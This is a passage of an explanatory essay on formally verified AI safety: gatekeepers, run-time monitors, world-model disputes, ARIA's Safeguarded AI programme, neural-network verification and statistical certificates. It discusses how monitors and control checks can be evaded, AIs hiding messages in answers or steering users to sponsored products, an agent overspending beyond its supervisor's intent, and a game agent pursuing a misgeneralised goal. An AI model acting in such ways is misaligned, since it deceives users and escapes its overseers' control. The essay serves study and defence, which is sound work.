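A rule about outputs makes P2 easy to satisfy, but the user may care about something else. Omar wants £500 in the account because his rent is due. Showing that a £300 spending limit protects the rent requires assumptions about his bills.

### Grades of guarantee

The word "guaranteed" covers claims of different strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. Methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every input if they ran forever, and level 8 adds a calculation of how much remains uncovered after a limited time. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero, that is certain to be correct relative to the world model. Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to check themselves. The group considers level 8 the minimum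 for a strong guarantee.

Nora Ammann, who contributed to that paper, later defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She distinguishes three kinds of proof, which would look like this for Omar's account if the agent spends at most £300:

| What someone proves | Example |
|---|---|
| A plain statement | If no day's bills exceed £40, the balance never falls below £500. |
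| A limit on a probability | If bills exceed £40 with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 each day, the balance stays at £500 or more with a probability of at least 97%. |
| Convergence | The longer the computer runs, the closer its estimate of the risk comes to a correct limit. |

The second row comes from adding the daily risks, since 30 × 0.001 = 3 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* = 0.001 per day, this bound is 97 percent over 30 days but only 69 percent over a year. With *ε* = 0.01, it is 74 percent over 30 days.

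Someone has to estimate *ε* separately from the proof, for instance from how often boilers break. An estimate based on past experience could be too low, because an AI that picks the plan with the best score under the model may favour plans that the model gets wrong.

### Gatekeeper, monitor and fallback

In guaranteed safe AI, a gatekeeper checks each action the AI proposes and allows it only if it meets the specification. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro describes a version in which the AI supplies a proof with each action and the gatekeeper runs a simple proof checker. The AI itself can be a network that nobody understands. P3, the premise that the system satisfies the specification, then becomes much easier to support, because it requires proving only that the gatekeeper blocks every bad payment, not that the network never proposes one.

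Suppose Omar's balance is *B* with *d* days remaining. The gatekeeper allows a payment of *x* only if

*B* − *x* − 40*d* ≥ 500.

Suppose that after ten days, bills have come to £150 and the agent has spent £100. The balance is £1,750, and the agent can now spend up to 1,750 − 800 − 500 = £450. That is more than the original £300 because the bills were lower than the model allowed for.

A run-time monitor checks actual events against the world model. If one day's bills come to £55, the monitor detects that an assumption has failed and hands control to a simpler fallback controller, which here stops all optional payments. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching a system off is not always safe. A self-driving car, for example, needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state.

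These defences do not protect Omar from the £900 repair, because the monitor detects it only after the money has gone. Even if the agent had spent nothing, a repair on the first day followed by 29 days of £40 bills would leave the account £60 overdrawn. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) explains that periodic monitoring cannot protect an assumption that may fail suddenly just before an irreversible action. Gopinath adds that the fallback's guarantee must not simply rely on the assumption whose failure triggered the fallback, and that a monitor should treat missing or stale evidence as "unknown". For example, if the bank's data feed goes down for two days, the empty feed doesn't show that Omar had no bills.

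### The dispute over world models

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson made a similar case in a 2024 essay. Ammann quotes the essay and replies that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That helps people find bad assumptions but does not make the assumptions true, so the dispute has to be settled case by case.

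Dickson says that proofs will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann answers that a simplified model can still be sound. An engineer, for example, may be right that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without knowing the exact temperature. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be narrow enough to be useful.

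Suppose Omar widens the model to allow one repair of up to £900 on top of the daily bills. Bills could then take £2,100, more than his account holds, so the verifier has to reject every plan, even one with no optional payments. Omar would need to start with £2,600 before anyone could prove that the balance would not fall below the floor, and with £2,900 before the agent could spend its £300. For every surprise the model allows for, he must either keep more money in the account or let the agent do less. That may be acceptable where surprises are small, but it can make the guarantee worthless where they are large.

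One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The ball's contact with the bat's soft rubber was the hardest thing to model, and a simplification with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann notes that this simplification has no certified limit on its error. The robot is therefore evidence that a rough model can be useful, which few critics would deny, but not that people can build a sound one.

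The two sides also disagree about DNA synthesis machines. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that a cautious test could be much simpler. The verifier would model how each protein encoded by a virus's genes interacts with every protein on the surface of a human cell, and check whether any of those interactions could help the virus enter the cell. The test would reject some useful gene therapies along with dangerous viruses. It would also cover only one route to harm, so a sequence that encodes a toxin would need a different model.

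Omohundro's answer is to have a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences, so that the machine need not judge safety. The proof would show only that the machine makes nothing outside the list. This is much more feasible, but the board must still judge which sequences are safe. If it approves a dangerous one, the machine will make it even though the proof is correct.

Dickson also argues that a guarantee about the world requires detailed data about its starting state. Ammann replies that this is true only of models that make exact predictions. If Omar's agent has only a range for the opening balance, £1,900 to £2,100, it can assume the lower figure and spend up to £200. The lower figure must still be right, and a £250 card payment that the bank has not yet recorded could make it wrong.

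Dickson also objects that guarantees may hold only for short periods. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough if people re-verify the system at the end of each one and shut it down if verification fails. But a gatekeeper that checked only five days ahead would let Omar's agent spend £1,300 on the first day. Five days later, the balance could be exactly £500 with 25 days of bills to come.

Ammann's solution is the black-box simplex architecture. At each step, the verifier checks that the system will remain in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. In Omar's case, this means the account must hold at least £500 plus £40 for each remaining day. The gatekeeper's formula already requires this, so checking one payment at a time protects the whole month, provided the model is accurate. The method works only if there is a safe fallback. A payments agent can stop making payments,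 but no similar step reliably undoes a false belief that an assistant has given its user.

Physical systems raise a further difficulty. Dickson notes that the engineers behind the Perseverance Mars mission verified the onboard software but not the landing, and that a short circuit could still have caused the software to fail. Ammann accepts that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones she hopes for and take a lot of labour, but she expects AI to help experts write the models. Omohundro points out that engineers already manage complexity with simplified models. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave, and people can design other systems with verification in mind. This argument is strongest for things that people build and can test many times, and weaker for things nobody designed, such as Omar's expenses or the people an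 AI system talks to.

The opponents disagree less than they seem to. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be one of several safety methods and considers run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but says monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. If the guarantee is conditional, monitoring is useful because it checks whether the condition still holds. But most people would expect more than a conditional guarantee from the name "guaranteed safe AI", and one commenter who works on the approach calls the name a misnomer.

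### Could a world model rule out manipulation?

When an AI system advises people, the hardest part of the world to model is the person it advises. A critic commenting on Ammann's essay asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it.

Suppose the specification for Dana's shopping assistant requires that its messages never lead her to choose a worse record player than she would have chosen alone. Under a very cautious model, Dana might choose any record player after reading any message. That model is sound, but no message can pass the verifier, because Dana might pick the worst record player even after reading a neutral list of products.

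The neutral list can pass only if the model rules out some of Dana's possible reactions. The evidence for ruling them out would come from studies like the e-book experiment with persuasive chatbots, but that experiment reports averages over groups of people. Those averages set no limit on how a particular sentence might affect Dana, especially if a capable system chose it for its effect on her.

Another commenter suggests limiting how much information the AI can send. The idea comes from Ammann's defence against hidden messages in an AI's answers. She proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. As a model of psychology, the commenter assumes that people are safe from any message shorter than *N* bits. The commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for *N*, that it would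 depend on the period over which the bits arrive, and that an AI could also send information through the time it takes to answer.

A more basic problem is that a strict limit on how many bits an assistant can output could allow a biased recommendation but forbid the explanation that might help the user notice the bias. For example, a shopping assistant needs only three bits to name one of eight record players, which is enough to steer Dana to a sponsored one. Explaining the choice would take hundreds of bits.

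Supporters of guaranteed safe AI largely concede this case. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She also thinks it is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out over a large group. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, since the same advice can help one person and hurt another. A rule against advice that the AI believes is harmful would avoid this problem, but it would require a reliable way to find out what a network believes.

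Developers can still prove that the assistant follows rules about its outputs, such as the earlier rule against hidden payments. Such a proof needs no model of Dana's mind because the rule concerns only what the assistant shows her. The proof removes one cause of bad advice but doesn't establish how the remaining advice affects her.

### The lock bet and the ARIA programme

Hatfield-Dodds has also called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds had already bet against one possible demonstration, a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked, which Goldhaber and Omohundro included among the projects in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt the lock or that the attempt would fail, and staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

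Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has formally verified a lock design against mechanical picking and made at least three locks to that design. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks exist, experts can study the design before trying to pick one, and the other side wins if they have made credible attempts by the end of 2027 and failed. If there are no credible attempts, each side gives half its stake to charity. As of early December 2026, the first deadline is a few weeks away.

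A lock is a good test because it is small, its physics is well understood, and it faces a human adversary. Commenters still asked what would count as picking it, and one thought defining this well would be a large part of the work. This is the problem of P1 again. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be evidence about people's priorities more than about whether such a lock is possible.

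Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is a far larger effort. David Dalrymple originally directed the programme. Its first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

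In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced a change of course. The agency cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

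By May 2026, Ammann was the programme's director. Her new plan, *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* (2026), reports that ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to the tools. She also judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. It still includes research on run-time monitoring and on how the public could contribute to specifications.

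Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) also focused on software. He reported that AI could write formally verified code for 82 percent of test problems in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean, and that his team was working on the messaging app Signal.

ARIA attributes the new focus to rapid AI progress and the need for faster results, which it can get from software, so the shift does not show that world modelling failed. But world models are also easiest to write for software, so a verified firewall would leave most of Dickson's objections untested. ARIA hopes to extend the programme later to energy, transport and medical devices, which would test those objections properly.

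### Checking agents' actions as they run

Researchers have built small gatekeepers for AI agents that use software tools to do things like send money or edit a database. Such an agent's world consists largely of records and permissions, which are much easier to model than a boiler or a person.

*ActGov* (2026) describes a monitor that lets an agent use a tool only if a formally verified policy allows it. The monitor applies the policy to a short, structured record drawn from the task's history rather than to the whole history, so anything missing from the record cannot affect its decision. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from tests on existing security benchmarks, finding that the value of such checks depends as much on what the agent's log records as on what the rules can express. For instance, a rule against sending files to addresses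 from untrusted web pages is useless if the log doesn't record where each address came from.

Checks of this kind can also make agents more useful. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), short programs compare each proposed action with the policy and the database. They can raise the share of tasks that agents complete, because they stop an agent from silently damaging records it needs later.

Blocking an unsafe action can leave an agent with no way to continue. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan, which the system verifies before the agent uses any tool. If the system later blocks an action, the agent can return to the verified plan. Across several benchmarks, the agent completed tasks 1.7 times as often on average as the best competing methods and never violated the specified policies. This is good evidence that safety checks need not make agents less useful,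 although that usefulness is a measured average, unlike compliance with the policies, which the system enforces through verification.

Other proposals apply rules to ethical choices. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives each ethical rule a priority and compares the available actions from the highest priority down. Suppose an attacker asks an AI where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life, which violates a rule of priority 100, while lying violates a rule of priority 50. The program chooses the lie, although nobody wrote an exception for such cases. Some rules are strict, and the program rejects any action that breaks one of them if another action breaks none. If two actions tie at every level, it reports that the rules do not decide between them.

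Drechsler and Plump wrote a small demonstration program in C and worked through examples, but they did not test it on a benchmark. In one example, an assistant can either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the facts and let the user decide. The program correctly ranks the second option higher, but only because its input already labels the first as manipulative. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that if the input wrongly labels manipulation as harmless, a formally correct decision can still be the wrong one. Someone still has to recognise manipulation in ordinary conversation, which was the difficulty with Dana's assistant.

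Gopinath proposes checking teams of agents with many copies of the proof checker Lean, each responsible for one part of the system. Gopinath has proved in Lean that if each part and each connection between parts meets its conditions, the whole system meets its specification. The distributed version does not exist yet, and someone would have to prove that it matches the mathematical model.

In one of Gopinath's examples, a system obeys its formal rule but departs from what its supervisor wanted. Two agents share a budget of 10, but their supervisor approves only totals of up to 5. The first agent spends 2, and the supervisor approves this and lets the second agent act alone. The second agent then spends 6. The system permits the total of 8 because it is within the budget, although the supervisor would have refused it. The last approved record still shows 2. Similarly, when a user approves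 an agent's plan and then lets it work alone, only the limits in the formal rule protect the user.

### Forbidding harm and requiring benefit

In the original model of Omar's account, an agent that never makes an optional payment meets the specification but is useless to him. Most specifications in this field forbid harm, and a system that does nothing can often satisfy them. One form of specification in Ammann's plan for ARIA limits the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the system did nothing, so doing nothing meets it by definition.

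It makes sense to begin with prohibitions, because people can often agree on what a system must not do before they agree on what it should do, and prohibitions are easier to write. Ammann suggests specifying performance separately, so that the system must reach a goal while avoiding forbidden states.

Gopinath expresses both requirements in one formula. Let *L*ₛᵧₛ be the set of behaviours the system can produce, *L*ₘᵢₙ the set it must be able to produce, and *L*ₘₐₓ the set it is allowed to produce. The system must satisfy

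*L*ₘᵢₙ ⊆ *L*ₛᵧₛ ⊆ *L*ₘₐₓ,

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The right-hand side forbids harm. The left-hand side rules out a system that refuses every task. To show that safety alone is not enough, Gopinath gives a machine-checked example of a component that meets all the safety conditions but can never take an agreed step.

The two requirements can conflict. If Omar's agent must be able to make a £250 tax payment and a £120 loan payment in the same month, it needs £370, but it can spend only £300 under the original model. No agent can meet both requirements, so Omar would have to lower the floor, add money or give up one of the payments.

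Even the left-hand side requires only that the system be able to produce the required behaviour, which is less than a user might expect. An agent that could pay Omar's tax bill but never does would satisfy it. To prove that the agent pays whenever he asks, someone would have to assume that the bank's system is working, that the tax office accepts the payment and that Omar has authorised it. A system can often obey a prohibition by not acting, whatever other people do, but it usually needs their cooperation to deliver a benefit. A proof that an agent will help its user therefore tends to need more assumptions about the world than a proof that it will not harm him, which makes P2 harder to establish.

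## How properties of a neural network are proved

A proof about a gatekeeper can be enough to establish P3, the premise that the trained system satisfies the specification. Without a gatekeeper, the proof has to be about the network itself. Researchers can prove properties of some networks, and an example with two units shows how.

### A proof by hand

A neural network consists of many units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, then adds the results and a constant. In a ReLU network, the unit then replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged (ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0)). Training adjusts the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters.

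Take a network with one input *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(2*x* − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2*x*).

The claim is that *y* never exceeds 1. The simplest method calculates the range of each quantity in turn. Since 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because the method treats the units separately and so includes the case where both reach 1 together. The first unit reaches 1 only at *x* = 1, and the second only at *x* = 0.

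Splitting the inputs at *x* = 0.5 solves the problem. In the lower half, 2*x* − 1 is never positive, so the first unit outputs 0. The second outputs at most 1, so *y* ≤ 1. In the upper half, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so *y* ≤ 1. The two halves cover every input, so the bound holds for all of them.

The split works because it settles whether each unit is on (passing its total through) or off (giving zero). Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and its maximum is easy to find. A unit is undecided if its total could be either positive or negative. Each undecided unit can double the number of combinations, so *n* of them give up to 2ⁿ. Some combinations never occur, as in the example, where the two units cannot both be on. But if a network has *n* separate inputs and each feeds its own unit ReLU(2*x* − 1), all 2ⁿ combinations occur.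 Ten undecided units then give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Exact search

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early tool for searching these cases exactly. It looks for a counterexample, meaning an input that breaks the property. It first solves the linear equations that connect the units while ignoring the ReLU rule, then repairs units whose values violate that rule. It splits a unit into on and off cases only when repeated repairs fail. If it rules out every case, the property holds. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

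Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and chooses among five answers: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the properties, which came from the system's design engineers. If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". Mathematically, the property is a range for each of the five inputs and a condition on the outputs.

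### Better bounds, fewer cases

Most leading verifiers now try to prove a property from bounds before they split anything. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain the main family of methods. One of them, CROWN, encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. If a unit's total *z* lies between −1 and 1, for example, then ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. In the network above, this gives

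ReLU(2*x* − 1) ≤ *x* and ReLU(1 − 2*x*) ≤ 1 − *x*,

so *y* ≤ *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1. CROWN proves the claim without any split, because its bounds still depend on *x* and the two occurrences of *x* cancel.

Sometimes the lines are not tight enough. Let

*w* = ReLU(2*x* − 1) − ReLU(4*x* − 3),

with *x* again between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5, at *x* = 0.75, but simple ranges prove only that *w* ≤ 1. To use lines, the verifier needs one above the first unit, which is *x* as before, and one below the second. Any line *λ*(4*x* − 3) will do for the second if *λ* is between 0 and 1. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes. Here the best is *λ* = 1/4, which gives *w* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 0.75) = 0.75.

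To prove that *w* ≤ 0.5, the verifier has to split the first unit. If that unit is off, *x* is at most 0.5, so the second unit is off too and *w* = 0. If it is on, its output is 2*x* − 1, and choosing *λ* = 1/2 for the second unit gives *w* ≤ (2*x* − 1) − (2*x* − 1.5) = 0.5. The bound holds in both cases, so the verifier doesn't need to split the second unit.

The verifier α,β-CROWN repeats this procedure on a large scale, computing bounds, splitting a unit where they are too loose, and computing bounds again for each case. The β part builds the choice of on or off into the bound calculation, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once. The method is sound, and on ReLU networks it would also be complete with unlimited time. In practice, it returns "unknown" if it reaches its time limit without an answer.

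Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network whose one hidden layer had 262,144 units. The weights took about 4 gigabytes, but verification needed almost 27. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed. In deeper networks, however, this method used simple ranges for some units, which shifted the bounds by almost 800 in one six-layer network. A second method, which divides only the stored weights, left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory less.

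### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier scores by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table shows five of the 24 groups of problems.

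| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence keep its label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about which advice to give | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image keep its label | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Tiny changes to an image keep its label | 160 of 200 |
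| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels keep the label | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu results show how much the methods have improved. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a time limit of about two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. For 47 of the problems, the tools found inputs for which a network broke the rule.

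How hard a network is to verify depends on its operations as well as its size. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLU. Their designers had already cut them to two or three layers, and the models labelled only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. The designers had also removed the easiest problems.

Training a network to resist small changes to its input makes proofs easier, but verifiers still fail to find them for many images. One such network labelled 85 percent of its test images correctly. For 60 percent of the test images, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that small changes would not alter the correct label. For another 14 percent, it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

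Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports a proof, people usually have to trust the tool. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs are needed because tools make mistakes. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Those problems were unlikely to expose a false proof, because their designers had left out most images for which they could find a counterexample.

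Certificates would also help people trust verifiers written by AI. Developers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Even a certificate would need to account for rounding, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but networks run on rounded numbers.

The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model from 2024, has about 500 times as many. A language model also runs once for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. It usually picks tokens at random according to the probabilities it calculates, whereas the networks in the competition give one fixed answer per input. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026),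 a review of 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025, still lists scaling to large models as a gap and language models as a subject for future research.

### Properties that are easy to write

Faster verifiers would not remove the difficulty of writing the property. "Small changes to this image do not change its label" is easy to write. Let *x*₀ be the image, *c* its label and *f*ₖ(*x*) the score that the network gives to label *k*. The specification is:

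For every *x* in which each pixel differs from *x*₀ by at most *ε*, *f*_c(*x*) > *f*ₖ(*x*) for every other label *k*.

The formula contains only the network's input and output numbers. It needs no definition of what a cat looks like, because a person has already labelled the photograph. This also makes the property weak, since a network that labels every image "cat" satisfies it for every photograph of a cat.

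The formula also covers only images close to *x*₀. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will meet in use usually have no precise definition. People therefore specify small regions around the images they have. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that real disturbances to images include rain and fog, which tiny changes to pixels do not represent well.

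"This answer serves the user" has no such formula. When Dana asks the shopping assistant for a record player, the network receives and produces text. Whether the answer serves her depends on what she wants and what the sellers offer, and the text may contain little of either. A rule about small changes does not help much. Changing "under $500" to "under $50" removes one character but should change the answer, while rewording the whole request perhaps should not. *Science of Safe AI* observes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these typically have no mathematical form.

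The sentence classifiers in the competition show how far researchers have got in verifying properties that depend on meaning. One classifier detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases, used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing these lists. The task was to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. Verifiers proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

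Even a successful proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. A paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The classifier only recognises the question and does not write the answer, so the proof cannot show that the user gets an honest answer.

Some rules that matter to users are easier. The earlier rule against hidden payments compares the ranking Dana sees with the one she would have seen without any commercial deals. The competition's old specification format could not express this kind of comparison, which involves running the same network twice, but its 2026 replacement was designed to remove such limits. If a small network with numerical inputs ranked the products, someone could plausibly write the rule in the new format and try to prove it. A proof about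 that network would not cover the language model that describes the products to Dana.

### Proofs built on an understanding of the model

General verifiers do not use knowledge of how a particular network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a trained network, aims to provide that knowledge. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it can make proofs shorter. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of inputs. For each model, they wanted to prove a lower limit on its accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

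The most direct proof runs the model on every input. It finds the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and adding a fifth number to the list would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues examined how the models work. A model gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. Given 50, 10, 10 and 10, the model attends almost entirely to the 50. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, it puts only 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53 percent, of its attention on the 50, so lists with close numbers are harder. With this knowledge, the researchers needed to check only lists with at most three different numbers and could derive a limit for all the others.

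| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The researchers tried 102 strategies, and some of the short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves out small parts of the model that look like noise. These parts do little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. The same weakness made simple ranges give *y* ≤ 2, and it gets worse in models with more components.

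These theorems also concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3 percent allows wrong answers on almost 800,000 of the possible lists and does not identify which lists those are. That may be acceptable for a model that finds the largest number, but a user who needs protection from a particular kind of harm would want a guarantee about that harm.

Later work has extended the method to slightly harder tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes proofs about transformers that perform modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and related operations. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds, which supports the proposal in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) to use such proofs to judge explanations.

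The main obstacle to proving properties of larger models is that people have had to write these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* explores deriving them from a crosscoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal activity into simpler features. For part of the model it studies, turning the analysis into a formal proof remains future work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that explanations are often incomplete and that behaviour spread over many tokens is hard to explain. The review describes both problems as open challenges, not fundamental barriers, but the second applies to advice given to a shopper, which spans many tokens.

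### Statistical certificates for language models

Researchers can already give a weaker guarantee for full-sized language models by combining exact calculation with random sampling. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

BEAVER's exact calculation covers one prompt at a time. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response. BEAVER explores the possible responses, starting with the most likely, and an automatic test called an oracle judges each finished one. Suppose responses with a total probability of 55 percent have passed, responses with 25 percent have failed, and the remaining 20 percent is unexplored. The chance of an acceptable response must then be between 55 and 75 percent. Wadhwa and colleagues call a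 prompt risky if this chance is below 90 percent, so BEAVER could certify this prompt as risky without exploring further.

The statistical part extends the result to many prompts. In one test, the researchers combined 50 requests likely to produce toxic text with hostile system prompts, and drew 300 combinations at random. BEAVER certified 54 of them (18 percent) as risky for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. From this, the researchers concluded with 95 percent confidence that at least 14 percent of all the combinations are risky for that model. For three of the other models, the corresponding figures were 83 to 90 percent.

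The 95 percent describes the procedure, not the model. If many teams each drew 300 prompts and calculated a limit this way, at least 95 percent of them would get a true limit. Raising the confidence to 99 percent lowered the limits by only one or two percentage points.

BEAVER finds risky prompts more efficiently than ordinary sampling, in which a tester generates responses one at a time and often gets repeats. On the toxicity test, it certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the computation.

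A company would usually want to certify that failures are rare. Suppose the marketplace reliably tests 300 random requests from last month and finds that the assistant steered nobody towards a sponsored product. If the assistant steered users in at least 1 percent of requests, the chance of 300 clean results would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The marketplace can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. Among a million requests, that still allows almost 10,000 cases of steering. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the marketplace would need about 300,000 clean results.

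The limit also holds only while requests resemble those in the sample. Suppose the assistant steers 0.1 percent of ordinary shoppers and 5 percent of people who ask about loans. If 10 percent of requests are about loans, the overall rate is 0.59 percent, and the claim that it is below 1 percent is true. If a recession raises the share of loan requests to 60 percent, the same model has a rate of 3.04 percent, and the claim is false. An attacker worsens this problem by searching for prompts that make the model fail. A proof about every input in a region avoids the problem within that region, because it holds however someone chooses the input.

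Wadhwa and colleagues note that their results also hold only for particular model weights, for one way of picking tokens at random, and for responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, depending on the task. The computation needed to explore responses grows quickly with their length, and useful advice about record players might run to hundreds of tokens. BEAVER also requires the model's token probabilities, so a customer could not use it on a closed product.

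The results also depend on the oracle. Wadhwa and colleagues used a toxicity classifier, a set of rules for detecting insecure code and a list of private email addresses. Someone could try to certify loyalty by using an AI judge as the oracle, provided it always gave the same verdict on the same response. This again raises the question of P1, whether the judge recognises disloyal advice.

Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably replace checking its answers. Wadhwa and colleagues also studied two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the reasoning included a decision to refuse a request for toxic text, BEAVER certified the answer as risky in only 5.8 percent of cases for one model and 3.0 percent for the other. But even when code drafted in the reasoning passed the security test, BEAVER certified the final answer as risky in 22 percent of cases for one model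 and 49 percent for the other.

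## Whether a trained model has an objective that can be checked

A proof or statistical certificate about a network's outputs covers only certain inputs. If the network pursued a stable objective that someone could verify, people could predict its behaviour far beyond those inputs. Proving the scoring code correct does not establish what the network's objective is, because a network trained on the right score can still learn to pursue something else.

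### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

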